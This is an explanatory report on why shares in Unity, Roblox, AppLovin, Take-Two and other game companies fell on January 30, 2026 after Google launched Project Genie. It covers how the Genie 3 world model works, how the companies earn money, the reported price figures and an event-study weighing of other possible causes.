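# The fall in video game shares after Google's Project Genie launch

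## What Google released and how the affected companies make money

On January 29, 2026, Google gave its highest-paying US subscribers access to Project Genie, an experimental web app that turns a written description or a picture into a world the user can explore for a short time. The next day, shares in Unity, Roblox, AppLovin, Take-Two and several other companies tied to video games fell sharply.

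The press soon linked the fall in shares to the launch, though not always with confidence. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* treated the link as uncertain and called any such reaction premature. Whether the fall made sense depends partly on what the app can do and partly on what the companies sell, which varies considerably. Unity licenses software for making games but earns more from advertising. AppLovin sells advertising and no longer owns any game studios. Nintendo sells consoles and its own games, such as the Mario series.

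### How Project Genie works

A world model is an AI model that predicts how an environment will change and how actions will affect it. The idea is older, but a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term. In an interview for Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, one of the two researchers who lead Genie's development, compares world models with language models, the technology behind chatbots. While a language model learns by predicting the next word, a world model learns by predicting what happens next, given what someone inside the world has just done.

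Genie 3, the world model inside Project Genie, predicts how a scene will change by generating video frames. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, previewed it in August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) explains that the model generates frames one at a time, many times a second, basing each on the user's latest input, the description of the world and the earlier frames. Because each frame depends on earlier ones, small errors accumulate. Users also expect to find the same trees beside the same building if they turn round after a minute. Some other methods keep a navigable scene consistent by storing an explicit 3D model of it. Genie 3 stores no 3D model and relies instead on the frames it has already generated, with a visual memory of about one minute.

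Project Genie puts an interface on this model. The launch announcement, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), describes three activities, beginning with "world sketching". The user describes an environment and a character in text or with an uploaded image. The character can be an object. One demonstration prompt in 9to5Google's *Google rolling out ‘Project Genie’ to generate playable worlds* asks for an ocean of colossal waves, with the nose of a surfboard as the character. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, then draws a still preview. The user can edit the preview before entering the world, and can choose a first-person or third-person view. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, says that short, plain prompts work best and that an uploaded photo should have the character in the centre, with enough background to define the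 place.

The user starts exploring from that picture. Four letter keys move the character, the spacebar makes it jump or climb, and the arrow keys turn the camera. Genie 3 generates the path ahead as the user moves, instead of using a map made in advance.

The third activity, remixing, means building on the prompts behind an existing world, such as one from Google's gallery. Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, lists four things a user can do when a session ends: download a video of it, reuse the prompts, generate the world again or start a new one. Only the video leaves the user with a file, and none of the options produces a game that someone else could install and play.

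At launch, Project Genie limited sessions to 60 seconds, at 720p and 20 to 24 frames per second. The underlying model, Genie 3, could sustain a world for a few minutes, so Google set the cap below the model's limit. Gizmodo attributed the cap to the processing power needed to generate worlds, which is plausible, but Google gave no reason in its announcement.

Rivas and colleagues also warned that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond, and that worlds might not follow the prompt or real physics. The prototype lacked a few of the capabilities announced in August, including "promptable events", which let a user change the weather or add an object by typing while exploring. The underlying model had other limits. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had acknowledged that characters could perform only a narrow range of actions, that legible text often appeared only if the description supplied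 it, and that accurately simulating interaction between several independent agents in one world remained a research problem. The last limit matters a good deal to the game industry, which makes much of its money from people playing together.

Only US residents aged 18 or over with a Google AI Ultra subscription could use the app at launch, though Google later widened access. Published prices for the subscription differ because some include an introductory discount. *Introducing Google AI Ultra* (Ben-Yair, 2025) gave the standard price as $249.99 a month, with half off the first three months for first-time users, or about $125. The discount seems to have continued, as the price tracker SubChoice still listed a $124.99 introductory rate on March 1, 2026 (*Google AI Ultra*, 2026), so a new subscriber in late January could very probably have had it. The plan also includes Google's best chatbot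 and video tools, YouTube Premium and 30 terabytes of storage, so neither figure is the price of Project Genie alone.

Rivas and colleagues present Genie 3 as a step towards general-purpose AI, with uses in robotics, animation and recreating historical places. Google did not launch the app as a way to make video games, and the only games Rivas and colleagues mention are chess and Go, as settings for earlier AI agents. But in the interview, Fruchter said early testers were using Genie to explore game ideas, and that he expected it to develop into a medium somewhere between watching a film and playing a game.

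### What a game engine does differently

A game engine is the software that runs a conventional game's physics, graphics, sound and rules. Studios build on an engine to avoid writing that code from scratch for each game. Unity and Epic Games' Unreal Engine are the best-known commercial engines, and many large studios maintain their own.

*From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a game engine works with an example from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine first reads the game's state, a set of stored variables such as the character's stamina and the boss's position. It applies the combat rules to those values to determine whether the attack misses or does damage, and records the result. It then draws the next frames. If *s* is the state and *a* the player's action, the engine computes a new state, *s′ = f(s, a)*,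 and then renders *s′*.

Most world models have no *s*. They predict the next picture directly from recent pictures and actions, and anything they have learned about a world's rules exists only as patterns in how pictures tend to follow one another.

A game engine is deterministic in the sense that the same state and the same key press generally give the same result. A world model is probabilistic because it picks its next frame from a range of likely ones, and Google tells users that regenerating a world from identical prompts "can generate different results". Conventional games also use chance, for instance to decide what treasure a monster drops, and some physics simulations come out slightly differently on different machines. But in a conventional game the developer sets the odds and the engine stores the outcome, so a player who wins a sword still has it the next day.

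World models have trouble with facts that the screen does not show. The same sword stroke should kill one enemy and only wound another, depending on how much health each has left, but the picture may not show that difference. The world also has to keep changing while the player looks elsewhere. In an example from Li and colleagues, a player demolishes a building and leaves, and a model that works from remembered images may show the building intact when the player returns.

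Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these problems in *State World Models*. For example, a locked chest should open only for a player who holds the key, even if the first image is the same either way. They built 50 pairs of such cases. The two cases in each pair shared a first image and an action but differed in one hidden fact, so the rules required different endings. With only the rule in the prompt, the best of eleven video models got both endings right in 32% of pairs. One model, MiniMax-H3, rose from 32% to 64% when the prompt stated the required ending. It reached 92% when separate code tracked the hidden fact, applied the rule and gave the model the outcome to draw, along with a rough 3D preview of the scene.

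The tests covered models that produce one clip at a time, so they don't measure Project Genie's performance, and the results came out in October 2026, long after the sell-off. They do show that the models' weakness was largely in keeping track of state, not in picture quality. They also show that a world model and a rule-running program can work together, so it is too simple to assume that one will replace the other.

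### How the companies earn their money

Unity's game engine brings in the smaller part of its income, although the company looks like the one most threatened by a tool that generates worlds without an engine. Unity's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, divides the business into two parts. Create Solutions covers the engine and related tools, which studios mostly pay for by subscription; carmakers, architects and hospitals also use them. Grow Solutions consists mainly of advertising products that help makers of mobile apps find new users and earn money by showing ads to existing ones, whether or not the apps were built in Unity.

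Unity's revenue for 2025 was about $1.85 billion, with around two-thirds from Grow and one-third from Create, according to the German trade magazine GamesMarkt. Grow became the larger part in 2022, when Unity merged with the app-advertising company ironSource and more than doubled its marketing business's share of revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Grow brought in $338 million and Create $165 million. Unity's newest advertising system, Vector, accounted for 56% of Grow revenue, or about $189 million, which was more than the revenue from the engine and all its tools. Unity lost $401 million over the year.

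This limits how much of Unity's current revenue a world model could compete for directly, though the engine could still be important to the share price, since investors may value the two halves of the business very differently. Google already competed with Unity in advertising. Unity names it as one of the large companies in that market, most of which are also Unity's partners and customers. Unity lists the engine's competitors as Unreal, Godot, Cocos2d-x, the in-house engines of big studios and "various social entertainment platforms".

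AppLovin competes with Unity's advertising business but has no game engine. Its software matches advertisers, many of them game companies looking for new players, with ad space inside mobile apps, and AppLovin earns money when those ads bring results. It sold its mobile game studios to Tripledot Studios in 2025, so it had no games for Project Genie to compete with when Google launched it. Any harm would have to come indirectly, through AppLovin's customers or the amount of time people spend in mobile apps.

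Roblox's business is much closer to what Google demonstrated. Users build most of its games with Roblox Studio, a free tool that runs on the company's own engine, and other users play them, mostly for free. The company earns money when players buy Robux, a virtual currency, which they spend on clothing for their avatars or on advantages inside a game. Creators receive a share of what players spend and can turn it into cash. This business of user-generated content depends on users to keep making new worlds and to play in them together. Project Genie let a user make a world very quickly, but nobody else could join them in it.

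Take-Two is a publisher that owns Rockstar Games, the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto*, and 2K, a label whose games range from *NBA 2K* to *Civilization*. In 2022 it bought Zynga, a maker of mobile games, and mobile titles now bring in roughly half of its revenue. Across the company, most revenue comes from purchases inside games that players already have, rather than from first sales of new ones. In January 2026, however, investors were most focused on a new release, *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which Take-Two had scheduled for that November. Take-Two's exposure to world models depends mainly on whether cheap generated worlds could draw players away from very expensive handmade ones. It has little to do with selling development tools, since Rockstar builds its games on its own engine.

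CD Projekt, the Polish company that makes *The Witcher* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, sells copies of a small number of large games, with years between major releases. It has moved its next *Witcher* game from its own engine to Unreal, so it too is a customer for engines, and cheaper tools would in principle lower its costs.

Nintendo sells consoles and games featuring characters it owns. For Nintendo, Project Genie made copying a more immediate problem than competition. Gizmodo found that early users were reliably reproducing Nintendo's worlds. According to PC Gamer, The Verge generated imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda*, but noted that the tool had stopped accepting prompts for the Mario game before The Verge's article was published.

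## How far the shares fell on January 30, 2026

Unity fell the most of the companies described above. Its shares closed at $38.40 on Thursday, January 29, and at $29.10 on Friday, a drop of 24.2%, according to Stock Alarm's *Unity Software Inc*, a table of daily prices. Their lowest price on Friday was $27.54. By comparison, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 0.94% that day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[New York Stock Market] Falls on Warsh's Fed Chair Nomination*.

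In the table below, dashes stand for prices that press reports did not give.

| Company | Thursday's close | Friday's low | Friday's close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | $38.40 | $27.54 | $29.10 | −24.2% |
| AppLovin | $569.19 | – | $473.11 | −16.9% |
| Roblox | $75.73 | – | $65.76 | −13.2% |
| Take-Two | $239.27 | $211.13 | $220.30 | −7.9% |
| CD Projekt | – | – | – | about −8% |
| Ubisoft | – | – | about $1 | about −7% |
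| Nintendo | – | – | – | just under −5% |
| Electronic Arts | – | – | – | little changed |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | – | – | – | −0.03% |
| Capcom | – | – | – | −7.4% on Monday, February 2 |

The figures for the top four companies are solid. Take-Two's prices come from Stock Alarm's *Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc*. *Video game company stock prices dip* (Peters, 2026) gives Roblox's closing price and its 13.17% fall, which imply a Thursday close of $75.73. AskTraders' *AppLovin Stock Takes 23% Drop In January* (2026) gives AppLovin's closing price and its $96.08 fall, which likewise imply its Thursday close.

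The other figures are rougher. Quinn reported in *Gaming Stocks Slide After Google Unveils AI World Builder* that CD Projekt fell 8.00%. The company trades in Warsaw, where the session ends at about 11 a.m. New York time, so its closing price was final while the American shares were still trading.

Nintendo's main listing is in Tokyo, where trading had closed about eight hours before New York opened. The fall of just under 5% that Valentine (2026) reported in *Google's Project Genie Seemingly Causes Some Investors to Lose Faith in Roblox* is therefore almost certainly for Nintendo's depositary receipts, which represent foreign shares in US trading. Tokyo's closing time also contradicts Wccftech's *Google’s Project Genie Experiment Causes Video Game Stocks to Suddenly Crash* (2026), which suggested that Asian companies had largely escaped because their markets were about to close when the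 selling began. Valentine's Ubisoft figure is probably for depositary receipts too, since $1 was well below the price of a Ubisoft share in Paris. She warned that any small movement looks large at such a low price, and PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* described Ubisoft as apparently unaffected.

Shares in Capcom, the Japanese publisher of *Resident Evil*, could not react in Tokyo until Monday. PocketGamer.biz reported that they fell 7.4% that day but noted that the company had also just published financial results. Electronic Arts had agreed to be bought by a group of investors led by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and a company's shares tend to stay close to an agreed sale price even when the rest of the industry moves.

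### How the day unfolded

The shares barely moved at the opening bell. Unity's first trade was at $37.90, 1.3% below Thursday's close, and Take-Two opened 0.7% lower. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the business of games at New York University, charted the day for Unity, AppLovin, Roblox and Take-Two in *Engine Failure* (2026). All four start near level and drop sharply after mid-morning.

Unity's shares were already down about 21% by mid-morning, according to *Unity Shares Tumble After Google Unveils AI World-Building Tool* (Kumaresan, 2026), which includes a chart from 11:30 a.m. *Gaming companies with huge discounts* (XTB, 2026), a note from a Polish broker, reported declines of 18% for Unity, 11% for Roblox and 9% for Take-Two. The note is time-stamped 6:25 p.m., presumably Central European Time, which would be 12:25 p.m. in New York. In afternoon trading, Unity was down 21%, Roblox over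 12% and Take-Two 10%, according to the Reuters report *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (Kachwala, 2026).

These reports are inconsistent with a steady fall. Either Unity's shares recovered a little around noon and then fell again, or XTB recorded its prices some time before publishing them.

Straw reported in *Gaming Stocks Fall Drastically After Google Project Genie Announcement* that Unity was down 22.5% and Take-Two 10.56% on Friday, but didn't say at what time. At their lowest that day, Unity traded at $27.54, 28.3% below Thursday's close, and Take-Two at $211.13, 11.8% below. Take-Two hit its low in the morning, according to Valentine, but the time of Unity's low is uncertain.

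By the close, Take-Two had regained about a third of its loss and Unity only about a seventh. Roblox showed little sign of recovery. It was down 11% in XTB's note and a little over 12% in Kachwala's report, and it finished the day down 13.2%.

Investors traded 86.9 million Unity shares on Friday, nearly ten times Thursday's 8.95 million. Take-Two's volume rose from 1.9 million shares to 9.1 million.

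### Why the published figures disagree

The reported losses differ mostly because they were measured at different times of day. Kachwala's percentages were taken during trading, but other outlets repeated them after the close as the losses for the day. heise online's *Google's new AI tool causes gaming stocks to plummet* gave Friday's falls as 10% for Take-Two, 12% for Roblox and 21% for Unity, and Quinn used the same three numbers. These figures overstate Take-Two's loss at the close by about two percentage points and understate Unity's by about three. Wccftech wrote on Saturday that Unity had fallen 18.8% "yesterday", which understates its loss by more than five points.

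The size of the fall also depends on the starting price. The standard measure runs from one day's close to the next. Van Dreunen's text gives falls of 24% for Unity, 17% for AppLovin, 14% for Roblox and 8% for Take-Two, all roughly in line with that measure. The prices on his chart show smaller falls for three of the four, with AppLovin down 14% (from $558.29 to $480.00), Roblox down 12% and Take-Two down 6%. The chart's starting price for AppLovin is about $11 below Thursday's close, so it misses the earlier part of the fall, and its final price is nearly $7 above the official close.

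A few figures are simply wrong. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* reported that Unity had gone from $38.40 to as low as $27.80, "a drop of 35%". The two prices are plausible, but the percentage does not follow from them:

(38.40 − 27.80) ÷ 38.40 = 10.60 ÷ 38.40 = 27.6%

The source of the 35% figure is unclear. Dividing by the lower price instead of the starting one, a common mistake, would give 38%. God is Geek's *Google’s Project Genie sparks market crash as gaming giants bleed billions* gave Unity's fall as about 30%, which is closer but still too high, since Unity was down less than 29% even at its lowest point in Friday's session.

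### How much market value the companies lost

A company's loss in market value on a given day is the fall in its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Published totals of these losses for January 30 range from about $15 billion to $47 billion.

The lower total comes from Fintool's *Google's AI World Generator Wipes $15 Billion Off Gaming Stocks* (2026), an automated market report that is also the source of the Alphabet figure in the table above. It gave losses of $4.1 billion for Unity, $6.9 billion for Roblox and $3.9 billion for Take-Two. Its prices, such as $28.83 for Unity, differ slightly from the closing prices, probably because Fintool took them shortly before the end of trading. But its losses imply share counts of about 428 million for Unity, 706 million for Roblox and 185 million for Take-Two, which can be combined with the closing prices. AppLovin, which Fintool left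 out, had roughly 340 million shares.

| Company | Shares (millions, approx.) | Fall per share | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 428 | $9.30 | $4.0 billion |
| Roblox | 706 | $9.97 | $7.0 billion |
| Take-Two | 185 | $18.97 | $3.5 billion |
| AppLovin | 340 | $96.08 | $32.7 billion |

Without AppLovin the loss is about $14.5 billion. With it, the loss is about $47 billion.

*The Genie Effect* (2026), an essay on soychristian.pages.dev, gives the same total and lists AppLovin among the companies that fell. AppLovin very probably accounts for the gap between the two published totals, though the essay does not show how it reached its total, and some of its details are badly wrong. It puts Unity's loss at $2.1 billion, about half the real amount, and reports that Roblox fell from $58.20 to $50.63, although the shares never closed below $65 that week.

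The totals differ mainly in whether they include AppLovin, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the $47 billion. AppLovin is an advertising business and arguably not a game company, so about $15 billion is the better figure for the value lost by companies that make games or the tools and platforms for them. That figure would be somewhat higher if it included CD Projekt, Nintendo and Ubisoft.

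These are all paper losses. The number of Unity shares traded on Friday equaled about a fifth of the company's total, and some of those shares probably changed hands more than once. The price set in those trades also determined the value of the shares that weren't traded.

### How unusual the fall was

January 30 appears to have been Unity's worst day since May 11, 2022, when its shares lost about 37% after faults in its advertising system led it to cut its revenue forecast. Fintool called the January 30 fall Unity's "worst one-day crash since 2002", but the year is probably a slip for 2022. StatMuse's price data for Unity begins on September 18, 2020, the day its shares started trading.

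Between November 10 and January 29, Unity's largest one-day loss was about 8%, on January 14. Its fall on January 30 was three times as large. Take-Two's share price is normally much steadier, and from early December to January 29 it never fell by as much as 2% in a day. Its 7.9% fall on January 30 was more than four times its largest one-day loss in that period. Take-Two's fall was therefore more unusual relative to its own recent record, even though Unity's percentage loss was three times as large.

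Valentine reported that Unity, Roblox and Take-Two had all reached six-month lows. All three had already been falling. Roblox had been drifting down since November, and Take-Two had lost 7% since January 5. Unity had fallen 19% from its January 12 close of $47.29 by the evening of January 29, including a 4.4% drop on the day Google opened Project Genie.

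## Whether Project Genie caused the fall

Seeking Alpha, a website for investors, covered the fall under the headline "Video game stocks nosedive as Google's 'Project Genie' allows virtual world creation". The word "as" links the two events in time without stating that one caused the other. Barron's directly blamed Project Genie in its headline, "Google's Project Genie Hammers Gaming Stocks", and Kachwala, writing for Reuters, mentioned no other cause. Yahoo! Finance's *Is Google's Project Genie Quietly Rewriting Unity (U)'s Competitive Edge* also tied the sell-off to the announcement, but added that it mostly sharpened questions investors already had about Unity. Tyler Wilde of PC Gamer used an "if" when repeating the connection Seeking Alpha had made, and pointed out that Google had first shown the technology the year before.

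Headlines are weak evidence of cause, because a reporter who has to explain a fall within a couple of hours will look for the biggest recent news about the companies, and there is nearly always some. What analysts wrote that day is stronger evidence, because they talk to the fund managers who trade the shares. Video Games Chronicle quoted two analysts, Dylan Becker of William Blair and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI, who both assumed investors were reacting to Project Genie and thought they were overreacting. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, also seems to have thought Project Genie was the cause. According to mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets*, he responded to the fall with posts on X and LinkedIn about the shortcomings of Project Genie's output.

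Those who blamed Project Genie for the fall could all have been wrong. The shares had been falling for weeks, the wider market also fell that Friday, and AppLovin had separate problems.

### The case for other causes

Before trading opened on January 30, President Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, as the Fed's next chair. The Asia Business Daily blamed the nomination for the day's fall in American shares. Many investors expected Warsh to be tough on inflation, which tends to mean higher interest rates. Higher rates do the most harm to the shares of companies whose profits lie far in the future, such as Unity, which was losing money.

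An inflation figure released the same morning pointed the same way. Briefing.com's *Stocks retreat but pare losses in final January session* (2026) reports that producer prices rose 0.5% in December, against a forecast of 0.2%. The Nasdaq closed down 0.9% and the technology shares in the S&P 500 down 1.3%. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, lost 1.6%, and an index of chipmakers lost 3.9%. Gold fell 11% and silver 32%, very large moves for metals. Losses that large can force investors who have borrowed money to sell other holdings, including shares that have had no bad news.

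Software companies had been losing value for most of the month. On January 12 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out office tasks on a user's computer, and investors began selling shares of companies whose products it might replace. This was an early case of what traders came to call the AI scare trade, in which shares of an industry drop soon after the release of an AI product that seems to threaten it. According to an analysis by the research firm Prometeia, summarised in FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*, investors had been pricing in productivity gains across the whole economy but then turned cautious, and in some cases openly pessimistic, especially about services companies.

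Unity fits this account well. In the weeks before the launch, its shares fell 19% from their close on January 12, the day Cowork came out. According to a Yahoo! Finance headline, Unity lost 31% in a single week. If that was the week ending January 30, the shares began it at about $42 and had already lost around 9% by Thursday evening.

The other companies had their own problems. Roblox's shares had been falling since November. CapitalWatch had published a report making the case for betting against AppLovin, whose shares were also very expensive relative to its profits and so could fall a long way if investors lost confidence.

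The sceptical account is that nervous investors were already selling software and game shares, that a bad day for the market sped up the selling, and that Project Genie's launch happened to coincide with it. This account is reasonable, and most of its claims are true, but it is less able to explain how far the shares fell and at what time of day.

### What the market can explain

Economists deal with the first part of that question by means of an event study. They pick the date of a piece of news and estimate, from an earlier period, how a share normally moves when the market moves. They then work out what the share should have done on the day if nothing unusual had happened, and subtract that from what it did. The remainder is the abnormal return. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses the standard formula:

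abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

Here R is the share's return on the day and Rₘ is the return of the market or some other benchmark. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the benchmark is flat, and beta (β) is how strongly the share responds to the benchmark. Gong estimates alpha and beta over roughly a hundred trading days ending twenty days before the event, so that early rumours do not distort them.

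For Unity, take a beta of 2, meaning that the share usually moves twice as far as the market, and leave alpha at zero for the moment. The Nasdaq fell 0.94%, so Unity should have fallen 1.9%:

−24.2% − (2 × −0.94%) = −24.2% + 1.9% = −22.3%

The market's fall accounts for about two percentage points of Unity's loss, leaving 22 unexplained. The table repeats the calculation for three other companies, also assuming a beta of 2. This is almost certainly too high for Take-Two, whose shares are normally steady, and would overstate the market's effect on them. The last column avoids the assumption by giving the beta each company would need for the Nasdaq's fall to explain its entire loss.

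| Company | Actual return | Expected, with a beta of 2 | Abnormal return | Beta needed to explain it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | −24.2% | −1.9% | −22.3% | 26 |
| AppLovin | −16.9% | −1.9% | −15.0% | 18 |
| Roblox | −13.2% | −1.9% | −11.3% | 14 |
| Take-Two | −7.9% | −1.9% | −6.0% | 8 |

A volatile technology share might have a beta of 2 or 3. No ordinary company has one near 8, let alone 26.

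Unity's shares fell by about 1.7% per trading day from January 12 to January 29. If we use that rate as alpha, assuming the decline would have continued on Friday whatever Google did, the expected return is −1.7% − 1.9% = −3.6%, and the abnormal return is still close to −21%. The earlier decline therefore accounts for less than two percentage points of Friday's fall.

The choice of benchmark matters more for Take-Two than for the other companies. A beta of 2 applied to the technology sector's 1.3% fall predicts a loss of 2.6%, which leaves more than five percentage points of Take-Two's loss unexplained. The same beta applied to the chipmakers' 3.9% fall would explain nearly all of the loss, but there is no good reason to compare a game publisher with chipmakers, which had bad news of their own that day. KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, lost 15% after reporting its results.

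An abnormal return means little unless it is large compared with the share's usual daily variation. Unity's biggest one-day loss in the eleven weeks before the launch was about 8%. If its abnormal return typically varied by 4% a day, a high estimate given that record, then its abnormal return of −22.3% was more than five times the usual variation. Take-Two's −6.0% was also far outside its recent range.

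The method cannot identify the cause of the fall. It shows that something affected these companies but not the market as a whole, and any news about them released the same day would give the same result. The four rows are also not four separate confirmations, because shares in one industry tend to move together and a single scare could produce all four results.

### What the hour of the fall rules out

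The Warsh nomination and the inflation figure were both public before the market opened. The US government publishes producer prices at 8:30 a.m., an hour before trading starts. If either had been the reason to sell Unity, the selling should have begun at the open. Unity and Take-Two opened only slightly lower, about as expected in a weak market, and collapsed later in the morning.

Bond investors also did not behave as if Warsh's nomination had changed the outlook for interest rates. Briefing.com reported that the nomination barely moved expectations for the Federal Reserve's policy and that share futures showed little reaction. The yield on two-year government bonds, which closely follows those expectations, ended the day slightly lower, whereas fear of higher rates would have pushed it up.

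The afternoon's trading also fits the market explanation poorly. The main indexes recovered part of their losses from midday onwards. Take-Two recovered with them, but Unity and Roblox closed further down than they were in Kachwala's report.

The wider software sell-off does not easily explain Unity's fall on Friday. The sell-off was at its worst that week on Thursday, when Microsoft, the largest software company, lost more than 10% after publishing its results and Unity fell 4.4%. On Friday, Microsoft lost only 0.7%, but Unity fell 24.2%, more than five times as much as the day before.

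Unity was already down 21% when Reuters published Kachwala's story, so that story, at least, came too late to have caused most of the fall by giving investors a reason to sell that they had not thought of. News reports may well have added to the selling later on.

Unity made no announcement that better explains the fall in its shares. A list of its recent regulatory filings, published alongside the Yahoo! Finance article, has nothing later than January 15, when someone connected with the company gave notice of a plan to sell shares. Unity had last reported results on November 5. Capcom is the only company whose results may also have affected its share price, so its fall on Monday is poor evidence for or against Project Genie as the cause.

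### Which companies fell, and which did not

Each possible cause should have affected a different set of shares. Fear of higher interest rates should have hurt unprofitable American companies and had little effect on Nintendo. A general flight from software should have lowered Microsoft's shares too. An advertising shock should have hurt Unity and AppLovin, but not CD Projekt, which has no advertising network. Forced selling after the crash in silver should have spread well beyond one industry. Tesla, a favourite of speculative investors, rose 3.3% that day, although a report that SpaceX was considering a merger with it helped lift the shares.

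The companies whose shares fell had little in common besides games. They were based in several countries and earned their money in different ways. Video Games Chronicle published a chart that shows several of their share prices starting to fall at the same time. CD Projekt may be the most useful case, because its shares fell 8% in Warsaw, where worries about American software would probably have mattered less.

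The order of the falls also fits reasonably well. The company that sells a game engine lost the most. Roblox, which depends on users to build worlds, lost 13%, and the makers of expensive handmade games lost between 5% and 8%. An investor who had watched a demonstration of Project Genie would probably have ranked the companies in that order by how similar their products were to it. The fit is loose, though, because CD Projekt fell about as far as Take-Two, even though it is a customer for engines and should save money if tools become cheaper.

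Commentators stressed that Electronic Arts shares hardly moved. Outlook Respawn's *From Text to 3D Worlds* attributed this to the planned buyout, and martinsvanda, in *Gaming Stocks Under Fire*, called the company "basically immune to any news". That explanation is right, but it means the steady share price can't help identify what caused the wider fall, because the buyout would also have kept the price steady through a scare about interest rates, software or almost anything else. The price shows only that investors did not expect Project Genie to deter the buyers.

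AppLovin's 17% fall is the hardest to attribute to Project Genie. The company had no game engine and no games, yet its shares fell more than Roblox's. Project Genie may have affected it indirectly, since game makers buy much of the advertising it sells, and investors who see AppLovin and Unity as rivals may sell one when the other drops. But these links are weak explanations for so large a loss, and research on AI and share prices makes it even harder to explain.

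Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimated whether each American company's shares did well or badly, after allowing for the market's own moves, in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than four hundred AI models. Of all the companies now in the S&P 500, AppLovin had the most strongly positive score. By that measure, investors had treated it as a winner from AI, so one would not expect its shares to fall on a day of general fear about AI's progress. However, the score is a correlation over two years in which AppLovin's shares rose enormously, so it should not carry too much weight.

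Investors may have decided that morning that this kind of AI was bad for mobile games, and so for the advertising that depends on them, or something specific to AppLovin may have made its fall worse, or both. The CapitalWatch report could have worsened the fall by leaving shareholders quick to sell. The explanation affects how much of the loss can be attributed to Project Genie, because AppLovin accounts for about $33 billion of the $47 billion in lost market value. The link to Project Genie is well supported for the other $14 billion or so, but much weaker for AppLovin's loss.

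### Why the fall came a day late

Google opened Project Genie on Thursday, but most of the selling happened on Friday. This delay should not occur in a market that absorbs public information quickly, and it is the best single argument against the launch as the cause. Measuring the fall over both days changes the result little. Unity fell about 28% from Wednesday's close to Friday's, but the extra few points include Thursday's losses in software shares, which no one can separate from any effect of the launch.

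Mobilegamer.biz says the market was reacting to a "hype video" released on Friday. That would explain the timing, but the video would have added little to what Google had published on Thursday, so the explanation works only if investors respond to what catches their attention as well as to new information.

Share prices sometimes move sharply on news that contains nothing new. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), by Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, documents a well-known example involving EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about promising cancer research, and EntreMed held the rights to develop drugs from it. The company's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, although the journal *Nature* had published the findings more than five months earlier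 and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had covered them then. EntreMed's shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, and shares in other biotechnology companies that had no part in the research also rose.

The EntreMed case shows that prominent coverage of old facts can sharply move a company's share price and those of related companies. The Project Genie case is similar in both respects, except that prices fell. The parallel is imperfect because Thursday's launch brought some new information. Paying customers could now use the tool, and they soon made passable imitations of Nintendo's worlds.

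A closer precedent is the release of another AI model, R1, by the Chinese company DeepSeek on January 20, 2025. R1 performed about as well as the best American reasoning models at less than a tenth of the price. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that share prices responded mainly between January 24 and January 27, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia's shares then fell 17%. The market took most of a week to react to a model that anyone could download on the first day, so the one-day delay after Project Genie's launch is short by comparison.

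So the delay is only weak evidence against Project Genie as the cause. The selling probably began when it did because more investors had noticed the launch by then and had a day's worth of clips to look at, though the exact trigger remains unclear.

### Why nothing similar happened in August

Google had already shown most of this technology in August 2025, when it previewed a version of Genie 3 that could do more than the January app. If investors cared about what the technology could do, they had more reason to sell in August than in January.

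Unity's record is the clearest evidence that the shares did not fall as sharply after the August preview. January 30 was Unity's worst day since May 2022, so it had no larger one-day fall in August. Valentine also reports that Unity, Roblox and Take-Two all touched six-month lows on January 30, and those six months include the preview. The shares may still have dipped in August, but they fell less then than after the release of the product, which was more limited than what the preview had shown.

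One explanation is that access had widened. In August only a small group of researchers and creators could use Genie 3, and everyone else had to judge it by clips Google had selected. In January any American adult with an expensive subscription could try it, and the research project had become a paid product. An investor could sensibly treat that as news about how soon competition might arrive.

The other explanation is the mood of the market. In August investors mostly saw AI as a source of profits. By late January they had spent weeks selling software companies on the theory that AI would replace them, and they were ready to apply the theory to another industry. That mood may well explain why game shares fell by as much as a quarter instead of 5%, but it cannot explain why they fell on that Friday when other software shares mostly did not.

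The later falls in share prices support this. Martinsvanda, writing a few days later, put Unity's total loss since the launch at over 35%, and those of Take-Two and Roblox at about 15% each. By that count, Unity had lost roughly another 14% after Friday's close, although Project Genie had not changed. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google's Project Genie isn't an industry killer* described repeated falls in game shares over the following weeks. If investors had fully understood the news at once, it should have moved prices only once. The repeated falls suggest either that investors took weeks to judge Project Genie or that the wider retreat from software kept pushing the shares down.

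Access to Genie and the market's mood both changed between August and January, so comparing the two months cannot show how much each contributed to the fall. Most likely, Project Genie set off the fall and the market's mood at the time made it much bigger.

### What studies of other AI releases found

Researchers have measured how share prices responded to several other AI releases. Most of the effects they found are far smaller than Unity's loss, partly because the studies average over many companies.

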